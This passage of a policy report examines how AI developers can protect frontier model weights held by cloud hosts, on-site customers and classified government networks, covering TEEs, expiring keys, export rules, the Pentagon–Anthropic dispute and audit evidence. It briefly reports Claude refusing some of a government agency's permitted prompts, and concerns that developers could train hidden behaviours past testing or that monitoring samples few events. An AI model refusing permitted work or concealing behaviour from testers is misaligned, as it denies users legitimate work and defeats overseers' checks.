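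*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone, without physical access, to extract a root secret behind attestation from an older generation of AMD server processors. Someone with such a secret may be able to sign false statements about what a machine is running. As Pogorelec points out, a valid signature can't show whether the key behind it is still inside the chip. A developer should therefore be ready to remove a whole generation of processors from its approved list, and its contract should require the holder to replace them.

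AMD has responded in part. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the company's TEE, explains that current firmware checks a machine's memory at start-up and includes the result in its attestation, so a key service can withhold keys from machines that haven't done the check. But at least one later attack got past this type of check. AMD continues to publish security advisories on such attacks.

The guide also explains that AMD doesn't treat physical attacks as a failure of its TEE because the TEE was never meant to stop them. The TEE is designed to protect data from whoever runs the cloud software, but it relies on whoever keeps the machines to prevent physical tampering, and these are usually the same company. This is sensible for most customers, whose data isn't worth the trouble of tampering with a server, but it is a poor fit for frontier weights, which may be worth billions of dollars to a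 rival.

*TEE Anchor* notes that well-guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because an attacker has to install a device on the machine itself. Guards help against an outsider or a single dishonest technician, but not against the host's own executives, who control the guards. RAND recognises this problem in its SL4 requirements, which call for TEEs with protection against physical attacks. It noted that GPUs did not yet have such TEEs in 2024.

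The 2025 forum argument over Anthropic's hosts was partly about who counts as an insider and partly about whether a data centre can protect weights in memory from the executives who run it. Habryka's side argued that an ordinary data centre can't, although someone could build one that can.

A critic replied that cloud companies aren't insecure just because they rarely offer arrangements that require no trust from the customer. As the critic understood it, Claude's weights ran in a locked-down TEE that received keys only as needed, inside a building designed to limit what insiders could do. The same companies run top-secret systems for the US government. The critic asked which specific attack would get past all these measures. However, the critic gave no evidence that Claude ran this way, and acknowledged that some cloud companies employ former state hackers who are used to attacking systems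 built on minimal trust.

Research on physical attacks supports Habryka's view of the hardware, since it shows that a TEE in an ordinary server won't necessarily stop someone who controls the building. The critic's point that an executive would still need help from staff is stronger. How easily an executive could get that help depends on the host's internal controls, which neither side could see.

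The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* is more hopeful. It gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch "private AI clouds" by mid-2027. These services would process users' questions inside TEEs so that even the provider couldn't read them. The weights would also be readable only inside the TEEs, so stealing them would mean breaking the protection that keeps users' questions private. The post presents this as an important step towards SL5.

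Private clouds would give companies a commercial reason to pay for TEEs, since customers value their privacy more than the security of someone else's model. But weights are harder to protect than conversations. Each group of machines that serves the model handles only some of the conversations but holds a full copy of the weights, so a host that wanted to steal the weights would need to tamper with only one group.

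## Running a closed model on a customer's or a state's own machines

Banks and ministries that can't let their data leave the building once had to do without the best closed models, but they can now run some of them on site. This puts a copy of the weights in a building the developer doesn't control, sometimes in a country whose government could order access to it. The customer may now be the party best placed to tamper with the machines.

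In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first closed frontier model that customers would be able to run on their own premises. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer this for their latest models. Anthropic followed on 2 December 2026. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations expand their* (2026), customers can run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories, which AWS builds and operates on the customer's site. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

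### Who supplies and operates each system

*AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) lists the Claude models shown in this table. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) explains who supplies the hardware for Google's products, and Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* covers who can operate the air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks.

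| Product | Closed models | Hardware | Operator | Outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AI Factories | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable in some regions; OpenAI models | AWS's | AWS staff only | To an AWS region |
| Google Distributed Cloud, connected | Gemini Flash models | The customer's, to Google's specification | Google manages the software; the customer maintains the machine | Constant |
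| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Gemini | Google's | Google, a partner or both | None |
| Cirrascale's Gemini server | Gemini | Cirrascale's or the customer's | Cirrascale, as a managed service | None, except to load a new model |

Microsoft and OpenAI have also worked on placing models in data centres inside specific countries. Microsoft's sovereign cloud range includes national clouds that local companies run, such as Bleu in France and Delos in Germany. In September 2025 OpenAI and SAP, the parent company of Delos, announced a plan to offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies on Delos from 2026. OpenAI had launched a programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. The programme's first project was a data centre in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate.

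Humain, a state-backed company in Saudi Arabia, is another AI Factories customer. Its chief executive, quoted on AWS's product page, says AWS is building an installation in Humain's new AI zone. Neither Gulf project is proof that closed weights are already on site.

### What is public about protecting the weights

Google is the most explicit about protecting model weights. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says that confidential virtual machines (a kind of trusted execution environment, or TEE) and attestation protect the weights while they are in use. The customer has to buy a specific configuration, a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and give Google Cloud the server's identification numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software. Google could use those numbers to withhold keys from any other machine.

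Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company that began offering Gemini in April 2026, makes bolder claims. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, says in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in volatile memory and disappears when the power goes off. He says tampering shuts the server down and leaves a marker, after which the machine has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

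That description comes from a seller, and researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from commercial TEEs. A customer who owns the server can also take its time trying to do the same, though it might lose a server with each failure. It is also unclear how a disconnected server gets its model back after a power cut. Either it keeps an encrypted copy on its drives, or the service stays down until someone reconnects or replaces the machine.

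For AI Factories, Amazon states that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic". This is one of the clearest public signs of a flow-down clause between the two companies, though the statement doesn't specify the requirements. Сизов (2026) reports in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* that Amazon also says a new version of its Nitro hardware is one reason Anthropic allowed local deployment.

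Nitro is meant to keep out AWS's own staff. On a customer's site, the developer also has to worry about the customer's staff, who have no AWS login but may be able to reach the racks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* offers a better rule for the contract, which is that the platform's operator should never see unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. The developer could extend that rule to everyone with access to the building.

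The value of the weights a thief could steal varies a lot between products. Google Cloud's documentation for the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model that newer ones have overtaken, although Google has since put newer Flash models into preview. A theft would be far more serious at the customers' buildings where AWS is installing Claude Opus and, in some regions, Claude Fable, which shares its weights with the more restricted Mythos.

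### What changes when the customer controls the building

Microsoft's security post *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (4 September 2026) covers models that run on or near the devices that use them. It identifies two ways to steal a model: taking the stored files and keys, or taking the weights from a running program that has decrypted them. In a customer's building, an attacker may have physical access to the machine and plenty of time to try either.

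On a customer's site, unlike at a cloud host, the guards work for one of the parties the developer may need to keep away from the machines. AWS will also install an AI Factory in space that the customer leases, in which case the landlord has keys to the building too. Microsoft notes that physical controls have to address what software measurements can't detect. The contract could therefore require a locked cage that only the operator can open, tamper-evident seals, and cameras that send recordings off site. Failed drives and memory modules should stay in the cage until two people, one from each side, have destroyed them.

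Local administrators are a separate problem. AWS says only its own personnel may operate an AI Factory, but it can agree to nationality or security-clearance requirements for on-site staff. Google offers similar options for its air-gapped product. These rules reassure a government that foreigners won't run its systems, but they may worry the developer, because an operator cleared by the customer's state could feel bound to help that state.

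The developer can also ask for its own checks and for one approver from outside the customer's chain of command. If the customer maintains the hardware, as in the setup described in Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the contract should let the customer replace a power supply but not open the part of the server that holds the GPUs.

Local law can override any of these terms. If a court or ministry orders a bank to hand over a server, the bank's promise to Anthropic is no defence. A contract can require the customer to tell the developer about such an order at once, where the law allows it, and can place the key service in another country. A right to wipe the machine is of limited use, since wiping it after an order arrives may be a crime. A machine that never holds readable weights outside a TEE, and automatically loses its key when someone moves it, is safer.

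When the customer is a government, the developer may also find it hard to sue. The contract should name a neutral place for arbitration and include a waiver of state immunity. Even then, the developer may win an award that it can't collect, so technical limits matter more when the customer is a state than when it is a bank.

Security fixes also take longer to arrive. With the air-gapped version of Google's product, staff download the software elsewhere, bring it in on a portable drive and verify it against a checksum, according to *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Cirrascale customers that can never connect need a new server to get a new model. The contract can set a deadline for each fix, and the developer can enforce it by refusing to renew the key for an outdated program. The contract should also ban portable drives from leaving the site, because a drive used to bring in a software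 update could be used to take out a terabyte of weights.

Monitoring gets weaker for a similar reason. Microsoft warns that disconnected sites can't rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation, so they have to verify and enforce the rules locally. Even customers with connected sites often choose local deployment to keep the developer from seeing their data. Amazon promises AI Factories customers that model providers have no access to their content.

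On-site deployment is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic monitored Claude Fable 5. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to research and counter jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If Anthropic can't see what users type on a customer's site, AWS or the customer has to look for misuse instead. To detect theft, the developer can ask for records that reveal less than users' inputs do, such as the volume of data leaving each machine, restarts, opened cabinets and failed key requests. A disconnected site could hand these over each time it needs a new key.

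### A key that expires

Microsoft recommends treating the release of weights as a renewable lease, which ends when a machine can no longer prove that it is in an approved state. If each key lasts 30 days and the developer issues a new one only when the old one runs out, a site that breaks the terms at a random moment can keep using the model for up to 30 days, and for 15 on average.

This assumes that the developer learns of the breach immediately. If the developer takes 20 days to find out, it will renew any key that expires in the meantime. Discovery comes at a random point in a key's life, so the current key has an average of 15 days left. The site therefore keeps the model for 20 + 15 = 35 days on average. Shorter keys would not reduce the 20 days it takes to discover the breach.

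The lease has no effect on a readable copy that someone has already taken. If the model stays useful for two years after the breach, the thief has it for 730 days, almost 50 times as long as the average 15. A small chance of copying can therefore account for much of the expected misuse. With invented chances and immediate detection, the expected number of days is:

| Chance that the site has taken a readable copy | 30-day key | 7-day key | 30-day key, with half the chance of copying |
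|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 | 18 | 22 |
| 10% | 87 | 76 | 51 |

The first entry is 98% × 15 + 2% × 730. If the chance of copying is 2%, moving to weekly keys helps more than halving that chance. At 10%, better protection against copying helps much more than weekly keys, so a developer that distrusts the customer's hardware should focus on preventing copying.

An expiry date also needs a reliable clock. If the program takes the time from the machine it runs on, the customer can set the clock back and keep an old key working. At a connected site, the program can get a signed time from outside. At a disconnected site, it can count the tokens it has produced and stop at a limit, provided the customer can't reset the counter.

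An air-gapped site can still renew its key, but the process is slow. A courier can carry the attestation messages between the site and the developer, then return with the new key. Daily keys are therefore impractical, and 30-day keys might be a reasonable compromise.

### The developer's cut-off against the customer's guarantee

A cut-off that protects the developer can also stop a hospital or bank from working. The connected version of Google's product needs a constant internet connection and shuts the model down if it loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes. Google could presumably use this to cut off a customer within about half an hour, but a damaged cable would have the same effect. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes equipment "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". That suits a customer who fears a cut-off, but gives the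 developer no way to impose one remotely.

A site can get some protection from outages by renewing its key early. If it renews a 30-day key every seven days, it always has at least 23 days left when the connection fails. But a site that the developer wants to cut off then keeps the model for 26.5 days on average, compared with 15 if it renewed only when the key expired. More generally, if a key lasts *L* days and the site renews it every *r* days, the customer has at least *L* − *r* days left when an outage begins, and a cut-off takes effect after *L* − *r*/2 days on average.

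A recent US order shows why customers want protection against losing access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it couldn't quickly separate users by nationality. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

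Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Whoever was right, the customers had done nothing to cause the shutdown. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Access began to return the next day.

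Nobody was running Claude on their own premises during the 18-day suspension, so what follows is hypothetical. AWS operates its AI Factories, so it could probably have stopped the models there that evening. If air-gapped sites had used 30-day keys renewed only at expiry, about 60% would have needed a new key during the suspension and lost the model for part of it. The rest would have run without interruption. With weekly renewals, every site would have had at least 23 days left on its key when the suspension began, so none would have stopped.

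The cushion is meant to give customers that, but it could mean the developer breaks the law at every site with foreign users, since the order took effect at once and a disconnected machine can't receive it. A developer that sells long-lasting keys abroad should therefore find out in advance whether its government would accept a delayed shutdown.

The contract can also reduce the conflict by limiting cut-offs to listed causes, such as tampering, a missed security fix or a legal order, so that the developer can't use the key as leverage in a price dispute. It can give the customer a few days to fix a problem that doesn't put the weights at immediate risk. An independent company could control renewals under those rules, although a US order might bind that company too.

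A fallback model would help as well. The June directive did not apply to Anthropic's other models, so a customer with a key to an older Claude model could have switched to it. The customer would have to keep a second set of weights on site, but an older model is a smaller loss if someone steals it.

No contract term can fully protect a foreign customer from the developer's own government. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claude on-premises* that companies running Claude through AI Factories still depend on both AWS and Anthropic. Local deployment keeps the customer's data in the customer's country, but if the operator and developer are American, the US government may still be able to stop the service. A state that needs a guarantee against such a shutdown should keep an open-weight model ready, even if it is less capable.

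### US export rules on weights

The Biden administration tried to write general rules for exporting weights in January 2025. The US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It didn't restrict published weights, and it made an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries. Foreign data centres that wanted broad approval to receive advanced chips had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff.

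Those standards would have legally required foreign hosts to meet security duties, regardless of what a developer had negotiated. But most of the framework never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it. The department promised a replacement.

Individual approvals then partly replaced the framework. In November 2025 the department authorised exports of advanced chips to Humain and G42, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Such conditions make a data centre safer for any weights it later holds, but they apply to the chips. A developer can't assume that approval to export chips also covers the model that will run on them.

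The June 2026 directive went further by restricting access to two named models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. The directive's reach inside the United States was less new, because export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. This may explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff.

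The department removed the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The government therefore appears to control frontier models partly through orders and requests to individual companies. Developers can't plan for these as they could for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a model that is legal to place abroad in May could need a licence in June.

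US export rules generally don't count sending unclassified technology abroad as an export if it is encrypted end to end, nobody else has the means to decrypt it, and it isn't stored in certain countries, such as those under a US arms embargo. If weights qualify, the export would happen when the developer releases the key, not when the file arrives. A developer could therefore place encrypted weights at a foreign site and check the law again before each renewal.

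A contract with a foreign host should therefore make every key release conditional on US export approval, and settle who pays if the government withdraws that approval. The host should also record the nationality of everyone who can access the machines, as far as local law allows. Without that record, a developer facing another order like the one in June might again have to cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

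## Running a closed model on classified networks

A classified government network keeps out most of the people who might steal a closed model's weights, along with most of those who might check on the weights for the developer. Its guards, background checks and isolation are stricter than those of an ordinary data centre, but the government designed them to protect its own secrets.

The government may also see the developer as a danger. In September 2026 a US appeals court let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic as a security risk, partly because the company shapes how each new version of Claude behaves.

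### Which models are on classified systems

The best-documented case is Los Alamos National Laboratory, which runs OpenAI's o3 model on its own supercomputer, Venado. Venado must hold readable weights while the model runs. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes Venado as a shared resource for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. It isn't clear from public accounts who holds the decryption keys, who administers the software or whether OpenAI can have the weights deleted.

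Claude reached classified systems through partners. In November 2024 Anthropic, AWS and the software company Palantir announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude on AWS, inside a Palantir system approved for information classified up to Secret. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

The best evidence about who holds Claude's weights is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the undisputed facts in the order, Anthropic only provides the model, either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor (a company that contracts with the Pentagon directly). Once the model is deployed, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. Somebody else therefore controls the working copy, but the order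 doesn't specify which files and keys the Pentagon, the contractor and the cloud host each hold.

Other developers' models are available too. Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. Google's air-gapped product is approved for Secret and Top Secret work, though this doesn't mean that an agency is running Gemini there.

### What clearance and accreditation protect

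Four main rules govern a classified system that a contractor runs for the Pentagon. The Department of Energy, which owns Los Alamos, has its own equivalents.

| Rule | What it settles | What it does for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Whether a company may handle classified information, given its owners, managers and security | Screens the host or prime contractor, including for foreign control |
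| Personnel clearance | Whether a person may see classified information, if their job requires it | Vets administrators and technicians |
| Contract security specification (DD Form 254) | Which classified information a contract involves and how the contractor must protect it | Little, unless the government treats the weights as classified |
| Accreditation, or authorisation to operate | Whether an official accepts the risk of running the system | Adds logs, access rules and limits on connections and portable drives |

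These rules are hard to meet. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 it also received approvals for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are the highest levels for unclassified information, and Secret information needs a separate approval.

Much of the security on classified networks protects the weights as a by-product. Staff generally have to treat any drive used in a classified machine as classified, so a technician who walks out with one risks prison, whatever is on it. But US law reserves classification for information that the government owns, produces or controls. A commercial model's weights are a company's trade secret, and loading them onto a government computer doesn't by itself make them classified.

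Suppose an administrator with the right clearance copies the weights from one Secret system to another within the classified network, so that a second team can use the model. The security office may see nothing wrong, because no government secret has reached an unauthorised person. But a new group of administrators now has access to a copy that the developer doesn't know about.

DD Form 254 works like a flow-down clause, since a prime contractor must issue one to each subcontractor that needs classified information. The form passes down the government's requirements but not the developer's, so a developer would need a separate term in its own contract that lists the weights as protected, limits the number of copies and requires approval for new ones.

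Clearances also don't stop every insider. In 2016 a CIA employee took at least 180 gigabytes, and possibly as much as 34 terabytes, of hacking tools and documents from an isolated agency network. The agency found out about a year later, when WikiLeaks began to publish them. Its internal inquiry found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on portable drives. Thirty-four terabytes is more than enough to hold a frontier model's weights, and a thief who wanted to use them would have no reason to publish them, so the theft might not be discovered that way.

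### What the developer can no longer see

Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or directly see how the department uses the model. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The limits on use exist only in the contract. Before approving each new model, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it without Anthropic's supervision. Those tests cover how the model behaves, not who can copy it.

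A developer with a facility clearance can employ cleared staff, so it isn't always shut out completely. But cleared staff can enter a particular site or read its logs only if the customer agrees that they need to know what is there. Even then, an engineer who found a badly guarded server might not be able to describe it to the uncleared executive who decides whether the developer is meeting its own security standard. An outside auditor would run into the same problem.

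Asking questions can also make a customer trust the developer less. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon later cited an executive's questions to a contractor about a military operation as one reason not to trust the company. Questions about how the weights are secured or copied are less sensitive than questions about how the model is used, but a developer may still hesitate to press a customer that has reacted this way.

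Proof of deletion is also missing. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, but it is hard to find public evidence that Anthropic received proof that no backups remained.

### Section 1513 and what has come of it

Congress requires the Pentagon to create a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys, and to tailor it by weighing costs against benefits. The requirement is in Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

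The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the requirements will apply to companies with Pentagon contracts for the "development, deployment, storage, or hosting" of covered AI. Because the list includes storage and hosting, the requirements could apply to a cloud company that holds someone else's model. The state AI laws mostly don't cover such companies.

Section 1513 has two limits as a protection for model weights. First, it covers only companies that contract with the Pentagon, so it doesn't bind Pentagon staff working on Pentagon machines or apply to the laboratories' contracts with the Department of Energy. Second, according to an article in Lawfare, its standards are meant to reduce the Pentagon's own risks from adopting AI. A stolen model could pose such a risk if an enemy studied it for weaknesses. But a developer's loss of its lead over rivals isn't obviously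 a risk to the Pentagon, and a cost-benefit test may leave it out.

Under the section, the Pentagon had to send Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, but it has no deadline for putting the framework into effect. Public traces of the update or of draft standards are hard to find. Crowell & Moring note that CMMC, the certification scheme for defence contractors, began with a similar provision in the act for fiscal 2020 and took years to finalise.

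Related provisions have firmer deadlines. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists a department-wide AI security policy, due within 180 days, and a report to Congress, due by 31 August 2026. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that section 1533 gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to complete a framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements. Until the rules under section 1513 exist, a developer has to negotiate its own protection for the weights.

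### When the government treats the developer as the risk

The dispute with Anthropic began over how the Pentagon could use Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. He warned that he might otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws.

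The Pentagon's argument changed during the case. Under Secretary Emil Michael first told the California court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it had no way to reach a deployed model, and the government didn't rebut that evidence. The government then focused on updates, arguing that Anthropic, which supplies each new version of Claude, could train it to behave in ways that the Pentagon's tests would miss.

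The two laws are worded differently, and the two courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a system |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
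| Reason for the exclusion | Largely retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote "kill switch" didn't help Anthropic's case, because the company influences Claude through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also held that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

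Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism, though CCIA, a technology trade group, had joined a brief in the case.

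The Pentagon has reason to worry that a developer can build a preference or a hidden behaviour into the weights, because nobody can yet inspect a large model well enough to rule that out. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention saw a harmless version of this in 2025, when the commercial Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. But as Judge Lin noted, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The same concern would apply equally to OpenAI or Google, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

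Other government conduct supports the same conclusion. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports cited in the order, the National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

The appeals ruling stands for now. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive. The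 California judgment doesn't lift the exclusion, because it concerns the other law.

### How the ruling affects security terms

Several of the best ways to protect weights give the developer power over the customer's system. For example, if the model needs a key that expires, the developer can stop the model by not renewing the key. According to CCIA, the majority read "deny" to mean simply declining to grant or allow something, and withholding a key fits that meaning well. A developer that used expiring keys could not argue, as Anthropic could about Claude, that it had no way to turn the model off.

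The ruling doesn't ban such keys, and the Pentagon could agree to one. But a developer that wants government work now has a reason to give up control over its weights after delivery. A compromise would be to keep the key service inside the classified site, under an official who doesn't report to the people running the model. Trusted execution environments could still keep ordinary administrators from reading the weights. The developer would have no way to shut the model off and would have to trust the government to enforce the limits on copying.

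The government can reasonably ask for security duties in return. A developer could promise to deliver the exact version the Pentagon tested, with a digital fingerprint to prove it, and to disclose any change in training meant to restrict the model's use. It could also agree to support an approved version for a fixed period, so that a dispute over the next one doesn't leave the Pentagon without a working model.

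### The strongest holder or the least checkable

A classified site is probably the holder best protected against criminals, corporate spies and dishonest technicians acting alone, because it combines vetted staff, armed guards and isolation. Those measures are not enough by themselves to meet RAND's SL5. Foreign intelligence agencies also have more reason to attack a weapons laboratory than an ordinary data centre.

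A classified site is also the hardest kind of holder to check. Suppose, using invented figures, that its yearly risk of theft is 0.2% if it works as intended and 5% if it has a serious gap that the developer can't see. If the chance of such a gap is 10%, the average risk is 90% × 0.2% + 10% × 5% = 0.68%. That is more than three times the intended figure, but still lower than the 1% risk estimated in a thorough audit of a commercial host. The classified site becomes the worse choice only if the chance of a hidden gap is above about one in six.

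These figures leave out the government itself. The government wouldn't consider a cleared administrator acting on orders a thief, and the developer may never learn that its weights have gone to another agency or that someone has retrained them for a use it refused. Contracts are weak protection against a customer that has already threatened to compel supply. A developer worried about this can do the most before delivery, by choosing which model to send. A version built to refuse less, as government models often are, could be more dangerous if stolen than the version sold to the public.

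## Auditing a holder's compliance

Most holders of frontier weights are companies, not classified sites, so a developer with a right to audit can learn a good deal about how they protect their copies. The evidence ranges from a form the holder fills in to signed messages from its chips. No single kind covers every site, day and attacker, so a developer has to combine several.

A host's standard certificates are the easiest documents to get, but they were designed for other purposes. They are good evidence that the host runs an orderly security programme, but weak evidence that it could stop a criminal syndicate from stealing a model.

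### What each kind of evidence covers

| Evidence | Who produces it | Period and systems | Attackers it bears on | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The holder | The day of the answers; whatever the developer asks about | Any the developer names | Whether the answers are true |
| SOC 2 report (Type 2) | An accounting firm the holder hires | Usually 6–12 months; systems the holder describes | None in particular | Anything outside the description |
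| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body the holder hires | Three years, with yearly checks; the stated scope | None in particular | How strong each control is |
| Government cloud authorisation | An outside assessor and a government official | Ongoing, with yearly reassessment; the approved service and regions | Those who threaten government data | Protection of weights in other regions |
| Site inspection | The developer or its assessor | The day of the visit; one building | Intruders and technicians | Other days and other buildings |
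| Penetration test | Hired attackers | A few weeks; agreed targets | Attackers no better than the testers | Resistance to anyone stronger |
| Shared logs | The holder's systems | Continuous; whatever the systems record | Anyone who leaves a trace | Unrecorded or deleted events |
| Continuous attestation | The chips, checked by the developer | Each check; registered machines | Administrators and remote hackers | Physical tampering |

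Cloud companies most often offer customers a SOC 2 report, in which accountants give an opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, so it is the better one to ask for. Even in a Type 2 report, the host's management writes the description of the system that the accountants examine, and can leave out suppliers such as the firm that services the racks. If the report covers the year to September and the developer reads it in March, the only assurance for the roughly five months since is a letter from the host saying that nothing important has changed.

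ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. A company has to identify its risks, choose controls and review them, but can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. The certificate is often a single page, so the developer should also ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company chose.

A government authorisation such as FedRAMP is more demanding, because an assessor tests a long published list of controls and an official accepts the remaining risk. But a host's strictest authorisation may cover only regions reserved for government customers, in which case it does not apply to weights held in an ordinary commercial region.

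Penetration tests are the most direct check on whether an attacker could get in, because testers actually try to. They are much more informative when the testers succeed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an easy break-in shows the defences are weak, whereas a failed attempt doesn't show that a real state-level attacker would fail. A small team's failure is also weak evidence about a larger attack. Three testers working for two weeks put in six person-weeks, while the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to plan for an attack by about ten professionals working for several months, which is around 130 person-weeks if "several" means three.

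A developer that receives a holder's logs should ask what share of events they contain, because logs with low coverage can miss an incident entirely. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal AI use samples 0.2% of some traffic. At that rate, an incident involving 100 requests has an 18% chance of appearing in the sample at all. The holder should also send each log entry as soon as it is written, so that nobody can edit it before an audit.

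Continuous attestation is the only item in the table that checks every registered machine without trusting what the holder says about its software, but the developer still needs site inspections to catch physical tampering.

### Why hosts resist inspection, and how banks get in

Large hosts have decent reasons to refuse individual inspections. If a host had 5,000 business customers and each could send inspectors for one day a year, the host would receive about 14 visits a day. Each visitor would need an escort and might see another customer's confidential information or learn the building's layout. A SOC 2 report avoids these problems because all customers can rely on the same audit.

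These reasons are weaker when the customer is a frontier developer. Few customers have weights to protect, and Anthropic's commitment to Amazon averages more than $10 billion a year. A host can afford to escort a few inspectors for a customer of that size, but it will still worry about setting a precedent and has to protect its other customers.

The EU addressed the same problem for banks in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and covers financial firms and their technology suppliers. When a supplier supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the firm, anyone it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". Other contract terms can't impede those rights. The supplier must cooperate fully with on-site inspections, and the contract must set out their scope, procedure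 and frequency.

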